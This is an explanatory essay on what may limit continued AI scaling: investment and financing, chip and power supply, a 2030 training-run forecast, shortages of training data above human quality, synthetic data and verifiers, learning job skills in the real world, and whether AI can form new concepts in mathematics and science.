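The companies paid for most of the boom from their own profits until 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of the five largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. By November, Understanding AI reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were each spending more than their operations brought in. Google had never done so before in its 22 years as a public company. Further growth now depends partly on lenders and shareholders, who can decide to stop funding it in much less time than it takes to build a factory.

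Fast revenue growth has given reasons for confidence in AI investment. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Understanding AI finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment.

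Revenue is still small compared with the sums invested, though. To recover $1 trillion over five years, the industry has to earn $200 billion a year after running costs and before interest, and each further year of spending adds another $200 billion to the amount needed each year. Three more years of rapid revenue growth could cover this, but one bad year could leave a large shortfall. The money spent on buildings and power connections is at less risk because they last much longer than chips, which are no longer used for frontier training about four years after their release.

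The case for continued growth depends on what AI labour could be worth. Todd estimates that an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5 and rents for about $2 an hour. An American office worker earns about $50 an hour. If AI could fully replace such workers, companies could pay many times today's price for compute and still save money. Rental prices rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This is good evidence that chips were scarce in 2026, but weaker evidence about returns in 2029, when there will be many more chips.

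*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models this loop across the whole economy. Investment buys compute, and research on hardware and software increases the effective compute each dollar buys. Some of the compute trains more powerful systems, which raises the share of work tasks that AI can do, and the rest runs the trained systems, which provide labour for those tasks. The extra labour raises output, which people can consume or invest in more compute. The model finds the investment path that gives people the greatest benefit from consumption over time, given that costs rise if spending grows too abruptly.

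In the GATE model, tasks complement one another, so work that only people can do holds back output, as the slow part of a job does in Amdahl's law. But this also makes automating the remaining tasks more valuable, which gives investors a reason to spend heavily before most of the revenue arrives. On the model's standard settings, the optimal AI investment is far higher than what companies were investing in 2025.

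GATE is more useful for showing that very high investment could pay for itself than for predicting that anyone will make it. Investors in the model's standard version know how much training it takes to automate each further share of the work. Real investors don't, and competition may pass most of the benefit to customers instead of the companies that paid for the chips, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that companies were investing too little. GATE also offers a way past the limit in the table above. If AI raises world output quickly enough, spending can keep growing without taking an impossible share of it.

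If returns disappoint, lenders ask for higher interest, cloud companies cut their orders, and chip makers stop expanding. The IEA warns that the growth of data centres now depends on the market's expectations about returns. By November 2026, even in the boom, a fund of smaller AI infrastructure companies had lost more than 43% of its value that year.

Fear of such a bust already limits supply. TSMC has to pay for factories years before it knows how many chips customers will want, and its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in 2022. Building cautiously protects a supplier from ruin if demand collapses, but it causes shortages if demand holds up.

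A bust would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it. In the example above, if spending fell by half instead of staying flat, the world's AI computing power would still grow by about 40% in the next year. Cheaper chips might even help researchers whose employers survived. Cancelling new factories would do longer-lasting damage, since plants cancelled in 2028 would not be available in 2031.

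### A 2024 forecast for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 study by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, concluded that these limits would probably allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and it would continue the trend of fourfold growth a year. The study found power to be the tightest limit, while chip production would allow a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

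More than two years later, supply has at least matched their expectations. They assumed AI chip production would grow 30 to 100% a year. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 160% in 2024 and 90% in 2025, and estimates for 2026 imply another 50 to 90%. The HBM market almost doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Computing power grew faster still because each chip also improved. Spending by the large cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with a separate Epoch AI projection.

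A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need nearly 60 million H100 chips, assuming that each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the run lasts 100 days and uses 40% of that speed. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the run would need about 4% of the world's total at the end of 2030, which a leading company could manage. At 1.7-fold growth it would need more than a fifth, and no company is likely to devote that much to a single run. Less precise arithmetic, which newer chips do faster, could cut the requirement by half or more.

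The forecast is therefore on course, and it will probably hold if spending keeps rising for another three years. In the study, the outcome depended on whether companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars. They have since done so, but they would have to invest several times more for 2029 and 2030. If spending stops growing, a run of this size would more likely be delayed by a few years than never happen.

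### AI that speeds up its own supply chain

AI could also help make the chips it runs on, and it has begun to help design them. Genewein and colleagues list improvements to the circuits of production chips among recent AI achievements, citing *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025). *AlphaEvolve* describes a Google DeepMind system that removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The system also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Such savings are available immediately because they need no new factory.

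New chips take longer. The research firm TrendForce, in UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*, notes that companies settled most of today's chip projects one to three years before production. If a chip takes one year to design and another for making samples, correcting faults and starting production, AI that finished the design in a day would only halve the total. Testing is also getting slower. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the generation before, and that the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

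Better manufacturing methods take even longer to develop. TSMC is working on a successor to CoWoS that packages chips on large panels. According to World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝* (2026), TSMC set up a research line in 2025 and plans trial production for mid-2027 and full production for the end of 2028. AI might choose better materials and need fewer trials, but engineers still have to install the machines and measure how many packages are faulty.

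Even a large success here would add less than software does. The computing that a dollar buys now doubles about every two and a half years, or rises 1.3-fold a year. If AI doubled that pace, it would rise 1.7-fold a year, while algorithms improve about 3-fold a year before any acceleration. If software efficiency doubled every two months, it would improve about 4,000-fold while a company waited two years for a new factory. An explosion in software could therefore be over before the factory produced its first chip. If a shortage of compute held back software instead, progress would be limited by the slower hardware loop.

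Robots could ease these supply limits by building factories, power stations and more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers step by step, so that people with little training can do skilled work. That stage could begin as soon as AI was good enough, even without millions of robots. Fully robotic industry would come later, and how fast it grew would depend on how long a set of factories and robots took to produce another set like itself.

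If robot-run industry took a year to reproduce itself, industrial output would double annually. At first, that would be slower than the current 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chips. But AI chips are growing that fast partly by taking wafers from phones and money from other investments, and neither source can last much longer. Robot industry would expand the whole economy, so it could keep growing until it ran short of energy, land or minerals. Getting started would be difficult because the robots would have to make everything needed to produce more robots. If they could build factory walls and power lines but not EUV lithography machines, chip production would still grow only as fast as ASML could deliver those machines.

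## Training data above the human level

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, the size Epoch AI forecast for 2030, needs text as well as chips. Training takes about 6 operations per token for each adjustable number in the model. At the usual 20 tokens per adjustable number, a run of *C* operations uses

*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

tokens of text, or about 800 trillion for a run of this size. The best-known estimate of the usable text on the public web is only half that.

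In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers can lack quantity (more of what they already have, such as encyclopedia articles), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (skills missing from the data, including many kinds of work that nobody has recorded). More text can help a model match the people who wrote it, but surpassing them takes data of higher quality than people have produced.

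### The data wall

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the supply of public human text with the demand for it. In a 2024 revision they estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines hold about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of that is good enough to use, but developers can train on the same text several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. After both adjustments the stock comes to about 400 trillion tokens.

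The largest training sets then held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 400 trillion in about four years. The study's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. This practice could bring the date forward by a year.

Other sources of human text would have made little difference. Private posts and messages might have extended the supply by another year and a half, but using them would have gravely breached people's privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

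Developers stopped following the trend before they reached the limit. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost equally good at predicting text, although they were released nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

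Progress in pretraining then sped up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the prediction error of the company's models on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only in small part to automation. gw (2026), in the forum post *gw's Shortform*, interprets it as OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

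None of these explanations suggests that the field has run out of text. But the evidence comes from one company and concerns only code. OpenAI and Google had stopped reporting the size of their datasets by the time of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock is left.

The limited supply of training data matters most for scaling. Software progress reduces the need for data as well as for compute, and Davidson adds that researchers can use the same text in every experiment. He therefore doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back a software intelligence explosion.

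### Training on a model's own output

AI already writes enough text to make up for the shortage of human-written training data. By 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But Ilia Shumailov and his co-authors found that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the outputs become more uniform and less realistic, a problem known as model collapse.

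One cause is chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model can learn it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and each generation also passes on its own mistakes.

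Keeping the original data helps because the fact is still there for every generation to learn. Villalobos and colleagues cite Matthias Gerstgrasser and his co-authors among several teams that reduced the damage by mixing human and synthetic text. A simple case shows why this works. Let each generation estimate some quantity from data, with a random error of variance *v*. If it uses only the previous generation's output, the errors add up, and after *n* generations the variance is *nv*. If it uses all the data so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total. Its error then shifts the estimate by only 1/*n* as much, which adds *v*/*n*² to the variance. The total is

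*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

and never exceeds 1.64*v*. After ten generations it is 1.55*v* instead of 10*v*.

This prevents collapse but doesn't make the model any better than its original data. To improve, it needs new information about which outputs are good, and a verifier can provide that. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind on each attempt. If it tries each problem ten times, it will solve 89% of them at least once. A developer who can check the answers can discard the wrong ones and train the model on only the correct ones.

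In the position paper *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that the world is running out of independent checks on whether text is true, not out of text. This fits the record, since synthetic data have worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy. Davidson reports that elsewhere, purely synthetic data still often do worse than a mixture that includes some human text. How far training on synthetic data can extend depends on how reliable the verifiers are.

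### How a model can produce data better than itself

The clearest example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It improved by repeating a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search uses these suggestions to explore many possible continuations, then chooses a move. Because it has looked ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
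3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the search's moves immediately and predicts the results of the games more accurately.
5. The better network guides the next round of search, which then plays better still.

The self-play games are better training data than the network could have produced alone, because the search used extra computation on every move and the rules determined the correct result of every game. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the games never become too easy. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training.

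Language models can go through a similar loop. A model spends a long time on a problem, a verifier scores its attempts, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can also train a new model to immediately give the answers that an older one reached only after long thought. The new model can then start from those answers and think further.

Microsoft AI (2026) used RL in this way to train MAI-Thinking-1, a model for scientific reasoning and programming. The company built it from scratch without distillation, the common shortcut of imitating a stronger model's answers, so its improvement didn't come from a stronger model. Performance kept rising over thousands of training steps, but the rise was roughly log-linear, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 brings a certain gain,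 the next gain of that size takes another 2,000 steps.

MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a model can improve on its starting point, but not that it can surpass people. Mathematics offers evidence that models can surpass people, since OpenAI's models have solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for years. Each correct proof of this kind is a training example that no person could have supplied at the time.

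RL can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, the usual measure of prediction error, does not depend on RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference comes from RL. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to be, the 22-point gain is about what thirty times as much training compute would bring.

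Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time companies began to use more RL and let models reason for longer. But one of its four measures showed no acceleration. It uses programming tasks that give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies may have neglected this setting in RL training. So a shortage of good data can change which abilities advance first even when it doesn't slow progress overall.

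### The human-quality ceiling

Most efforts to improve training data still draw on what people know or have made. Developers filter web pages, pay experts to record their work, and build exercises in which a model must recreate existing software. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Davidson calls the best data that developers can easily obtain from such sources the "human-quality ceiling".

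To produce training data above the human level, AI has to construct better examples than any it has seen, which takes a lot of thinking and scarce compute. Davidson doesn't expect this to stop progress, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already write tasks that they could not complete themselves, and a model that succeeds at one produces data above the human level. But he expects each further improvement in quality to take more work.

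How much this would slow progress depends on how much of past progress came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gain came from data.

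Developers achieved those gains in data by collecting more web pages and filtering them better, but these methods cannot raise quality above the best human writing. If data improved half as fast above that level and everything else improved as before, software would progress at about two thirds of its former rate, so each step would take 1.5 times as long. If data stopped improving, each step would take almost three times as long. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. On these figures, they would do so only if data improved at less than a quarter of the earlier rate.

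The experiment gives only a rough idea of the effect's size because its models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, were tested on easy questions, and didn't include RL. Davidson also points out that developers are already close to the ceiling in many areas. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. The rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with a small effect, but companies were also using much more compute, which could have hidden a slowdown.

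### The paradigm tax

Davidson's other concern is about techniques that AI invents. In his account, the explosion starts when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress without people as its human researchers could without AI. He expects those systems to still have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than a person to learn something new. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as anyone takes in during a lifetime. They make up for this by working fast, running in large numbers and drawing on a vast human literature on current methods.

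A model learns about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the original paper. When AI invents a successor, no such material will exist. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next training set would help only a little, because a system with poor sample efficiency needs many varied examples. AI could therefore match people at research on the Transformer but fall behind them on whatever replaces it. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. He classifies it as a problem of coverage, though here the data are missing because the technique is new.

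If AI needs more examples than people do to learn a new technique, a company could have AI write a large and varied set of them, or find ways for it to learn from fewer. The company could also avoid new techniques, but it would then miss some of the best ones. Once AI learned as efficiently as people do, it would no longer need the extra examples. It might then even have an advantage, since people also have to study new techniques and cannot practise them in thousands of copies at once.

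One reader raised a more serious possibility in a comment on the essay. Good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running, and updating it quickly as the field changes may require human-level sample efficiency. If so, the explosion could not start until AI reached that level, whereas otherwise low sample efficiency would only slow it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be weak at inventing new paradigms. Davidson expects a massive parallel search for better learning methods to succeed, but he concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far, so the objection remains open.

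### Does the handicap stay the same?

Davidson argues that both problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Above the ceiling, AI has no unused human data to draw on at any step, so every step is harder by about the same amount. In his example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both steps 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still much shorter.

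Over a longer series of steps, the pace depends heavily on whether the handicap stays the same. Suppose that four successive steps would take 12, 9, 6.75 and 5.1 months without data problems, each three quarters as long as the last. The table shows how many months each step takes if the first takes 1.5 times as long, depending on how the handicap then changes or stays the same.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
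|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 5.1 |
| Always 1.5 times | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Rises by 0.5 each step (1.5, 2, 2.5, 3) | 18 | 18 | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Rises by a third each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Rises by half each step | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.6 |

If the handicap is constant, each step still takes less time than the one before, as Davidson says. If it rises by a fixed amount at each step, acceleration comes later, because each increase is a smaller percentage than the last. If it rises by a third at each step, progress doesn't accelerate, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows down.

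There are several reasons to expect some increase. Human experts can still write tasks and judge answers early in the intelligence explosion, but they will become less useful as AI surpasses them. Checking answers may also become harder. The paradigm tax could grow when one new technique builds on another and neither has a human literature. And if gains from RL remain log-linear, a company with a fixed number of chips cannot sustain them just by training for longer.

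Other considerations suggest that progress could be faster. Each time a model absorbs the results of longer thinking, the next round starts from a higher level, which is how AlphaZero kept improving without human games. Better software also reduces the cost of producing data, and the paradigm tax should fall as sample efficiency improves. Davidson also considers the possibility that data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Past trends would then already include this difficulty, and progress beyond the ceiling would accelerate more than those trends suggest. However, he thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely.

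The assumption of an equal handicap is most plausible in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers however capable the model becomes. It has little support for the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

In the law of motion, a constant handicap lowers θ, the progress from each unit of research effort, but leaves r, the returns to research, unchanged. But the ceiling could also permanently halve how many times data quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If two thirds of software progress comes from data, r would then fall by a third, from Forethought's median of 1.2 to 0.8, and the explosion would keep slowing from then on.

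At first, software would progress at two thirds of its former rate in both cases. Even in the favourable case, progress could slow for a while. If AI completed the first step before reaching the ceiling, the first three steps would take 12, 13.5 and 10.1 months. A slowdown as AI passed its best human sources would therefore be weak evidence that the explosion was ending, and the only way to find out would be to see how long the later steps took.

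## Skills that have to be learned in the real world

An AI company can see where its system fails at AI research, because the research takes place on the company's own computers. It cannot observe work in hospitals, shipyards or law firms in the same way. A system that became superhuman at AI research would therefore still lack skills that people use in most other fields, because its training data would not include them. It would have thousands of jobs left to learn before it counted as superintelligent. Some researchers expect that to take months, and others expect years.

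### Practice that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that the move from human-level to superhuman AI would take years. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on the tests it uses to judge its own progress without getting much better at the work those tests are supposed to represent.

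The argument starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it practises. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law. Companies now add many skills by building exercises for reinforcement learning. Mechanize, a firm that makes these exercises, says each one takes an engineer a week and addresses a single observed failure. Reed reasons that if training on one skill improved many others, AI companies would have shown convincing evidence of it by now.

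For most jobs, the data for such practice does not exist, and without it better sample efficiency does not help. The internet is full of descriptions and advice, but it rarely records the steps of the work. Programming is the main exception, because the code online is itself the work. Reed compares training AI for other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to get as far as it has in programming, and thinks most occupations are in that position today.

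Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. To simulate a market, a company would have to know what customers want, but customers reveal this only when they choose between real products. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with the board game Twilight Imperium. Reed spends weeks preparing a strategy for each game, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

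Dwarkesh Patel holds a similar view and expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves by working throughout the economy. Transformer quotes him as suspecting that models will need enormous amounts of recorded expert work in every field. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who suggested dividing data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, objects to the assumption that AI can improve inside an AI company without outside help. Reed credits Bradley with the further point that jobs change as AI spreads, so data collected in advance may describe work that no longer exists.

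This describes the models of early 2026 well, but it is weaker evidence about learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The argument about markets also applies to only part of the economy. It fits restaurants and election campaigns better than bridge design, where engineers already know what counts as success.

### Learning algorithms that transfer

In Forethought's essay on data, Davidson accepts that trained networks generalise badly but argues that learning algorithms can generalise well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. The Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion would only have to produce a learning algorithm that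 needs no more examples than a person does, rather than a system that already knew every job. The algorithm could then learn the jobs in the real world.

Davidson sees several ways AI could learn from less data, but is unsure about the most obvious one, training new models from scratch on fewer examples. In-context learning looks more promising. Here a model learns from the material in front of it without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it already needs far fewer examples than training does. Davidson expects in-context learning to become powerful enough only if models can carry forward internal states, sometimes called neuralese, instead of a list of words. AI could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or search for an entirely new kind of learning.

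A company could test whether its methods transfer to new kinds of tasks. It might develop a method on mathematics and programming, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. It would keep the methods that worked on all of them and use a few real-world tasks as a final check. People can do string theory even though evolution never selected them for it, so Davidson thinks companies that deliberately aim for transfer should do better.

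To gather data on each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience. If only one person does a job, AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice, which would take longer. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

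Some examples of transfer are stronger evidence than others. The Transformer learned to handle images and sound only after training on very large collections of them, so an algorithm can be general and still need a great deal of data in each new field. AlphaZero played millions of games, all with fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result. Human learning is the only example that is both general and sample-efficient, and evolution selected for it in the physical world, where results are noisy and often arrive late. This supports Reed's doubt that AI researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without trying it on a wide range of real problems. Davidson's tests would provide some of that range, but nobody knows whether digital tasks differ from one another in the ways that matter in the real world.

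The plan also assumes that the explosion in AI research comes first, but the explosion may itself depend on human-level sample efficiency.

### One job: the investment bank analyst

Junior analysts at investment banks build spreadsheets that estimate what a company is worth to a buyer. Much of the data an AI would need to learn this job is missing, even though the work is done on a computer and should be one of the easier jobs to learn.

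| What an analyst learns | What is available now | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| What a finished spreadsheet looks like | Textbooks, templates and finished examples | Little is missing |
| How to build one, including false starts | A few demonstrations that AI companies have paid for | Recordings of analysts' screens |
| Which assumptions a senior banker will reject | Mostly private drafts and conversations | Access to the banks' records |
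| Whether a forecast was right | Company accounts, published years later | Old deals with known results |
| How a seller reacts to an offer | Private calls and messages | Work on live deals |

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A thousand analysts working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks would record 680,000 hours. At $150 an hour, which OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers for similar work, they would cost about $100 million. Doing the same for a thousand occupations would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of what companies now invest in AI each year. Recording people in jobs they already have should be cheaper. Once one copy of the AI has learned a job, all the others can do it too.

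If a person takes three years to become a good analyst, 333 years of recorded experience would be about 110 times as much practice. The plan could therefore work even if AI needed a hundred times as many examples as a person, provided the recordings contained the right kind of experience.

That condition is harder to meet. A thousand people working for four months would record many parts of deals but few whole deals, and no recording would show whether a five-year forecast came true. AI could get around this by practising on old deals, making a forecast from only the documents that existed at the time and then comparing it with what happened. This would provide years of feedback at once, as long as the AI had not already read about the outcome. But old deals cannot show how a seller would have answered an offer the buyer never made. Reed's argument about markets is strongest here, and AI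 would probably have to learn this as junior bankers do, by working on real deals.

The banks might also refuse to share their records. Many companies regard private data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson suggests that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. A sale can fail even when everyone would gain from it. In Forethought's example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, their industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company can demand $4 because it holds the remaining data. That would leave the two sellers with $1 between them instead of the $2 they earn now, so nobody wants to sell first. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is, and expects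 competition to make companies more willing to share once one company in their industry has adopted AI. If they still refused, an AI company could set up its own bank, at considerable cost.

People who build training data are less confident about the recordings. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which supplies training exercises to AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it will "just produce slop". Recordings of people at work are probably too unstructured for present methods, though a better learning algorithm might make them usable. Reed expects the first round of recording to fail even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, and thinks such setbacks would delay the takeoff by several years. For the analyst's job, two failed four-month rounds would increase the time needed from four months to a year. With time added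 for live deals, one to three years seems more realistic than Davidson's few months, even if AI learned as efficiently as people do.

### The abstraction barrier

An AI that had learned every existing job might still be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be excellent at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. In that case, their superhuman results would come entirely from speed and memory.

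The idea comes from Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an agent with experience has to connect those symbols to the physical world. If so, a computer could never discover a basic concept by itself. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that Lerchner is mainly arguing against the claim that AI systems could be conscious. A program without experience might still find a new way of grouping observations that predicts them better, which is much of what science needs from a concept. Showing that it can't would take a separate argument.

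Genewein and colleagues consider a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They find it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That is surely right, but no person of that time could have done it either. People needed centuries of new instruments, measurements and concepts, and the model in the thought experiment has none of these.

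*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of the assumptions behind Einstein's general relativity but could not have proposed them. Einstein had very little data suggesting that a new theory of gravity was needed, so he could not have found the theory by looking for patterns in observations. He also could not have deduced its starting assumptions, since deduction needs assumptions to start from. The paper suggests training AI on physically consistent models of the world that include more than text. Ding and Wang likewise argue that AI needs evidence from outside language to tell whether a new concept matches anything real.

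According to the last two accounts, AI could overcome the barrier by interacting with the world, though slow physical tests might then limit how fast it progresses. Genewein and colleagues add that a large group of AGI systems might become superintelligent even if none of its members could form new concepts.

### New proofs and new concepts

The need to learn in the real world can be less of a barrier in mathematics, because proofs do not have to wait for experiments. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. The AI results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic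 produced with Claude in November.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight.

There is better evidence that AI can find new combinations of ideas than that it can form new concepts. According to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026), many of the papers that OpenAI released in October solved problems by connecting distant branches of mathematics and drew on more knowledge than any one person has. A system behind the abstraction barrier could do this too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 groups of results, though a clever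 new proof may use only old concepts.

It can be hard to tell what kind of idea a proof contains. In the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson contrasts two of Alpöge's results. In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way, and they soon understood why. A month later, AI made a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of plus and minus ones with special properties, but nothing indicated how it had done so. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis filled 17 million lines of code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon shortened it to 300,000 lines or fewer, and leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it. Such a proof could contain a valuable new concept that nobody has noticed yet.

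The results refute the strongest version of the barrier, that training on human text limits AI to what people can already do. But djbinder's count cannot show whether AI forms new concepts, because people chose the problems and stated them in existing terms. Better evidence would be a definition from an AI proof that turned out to be useful for other problems, or AI conjectures that mathematicians found worth pursuing. Such conjectures would also add to the supply of good open problems, which is a practical need. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up these problems like a non-renewable resource.

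The model's failures might be as informative as its successes. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them, mostly from a single prompt and with an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. If the model failed mainly on problems where mathematicians suspect that a new theory is missing, that would support the barrier. But *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve.

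The results are also consistent with Reed's argument, which would predict rapid progress in mathematics because a model can practise against a proof checker inside a data centre. That progress gives little evidence of how quickly AI could learn to run a hospital.

### A model trained on the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether AI can form new theories. The test is to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, as quoted in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). Hassabis considers finding a breakthrough conjecture much harder than solving one. In a January 2026 interview, transcribed in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said that solving any number of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős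 would still be far from true invention. The interview took place before most of the year's results. He has since come to expect AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

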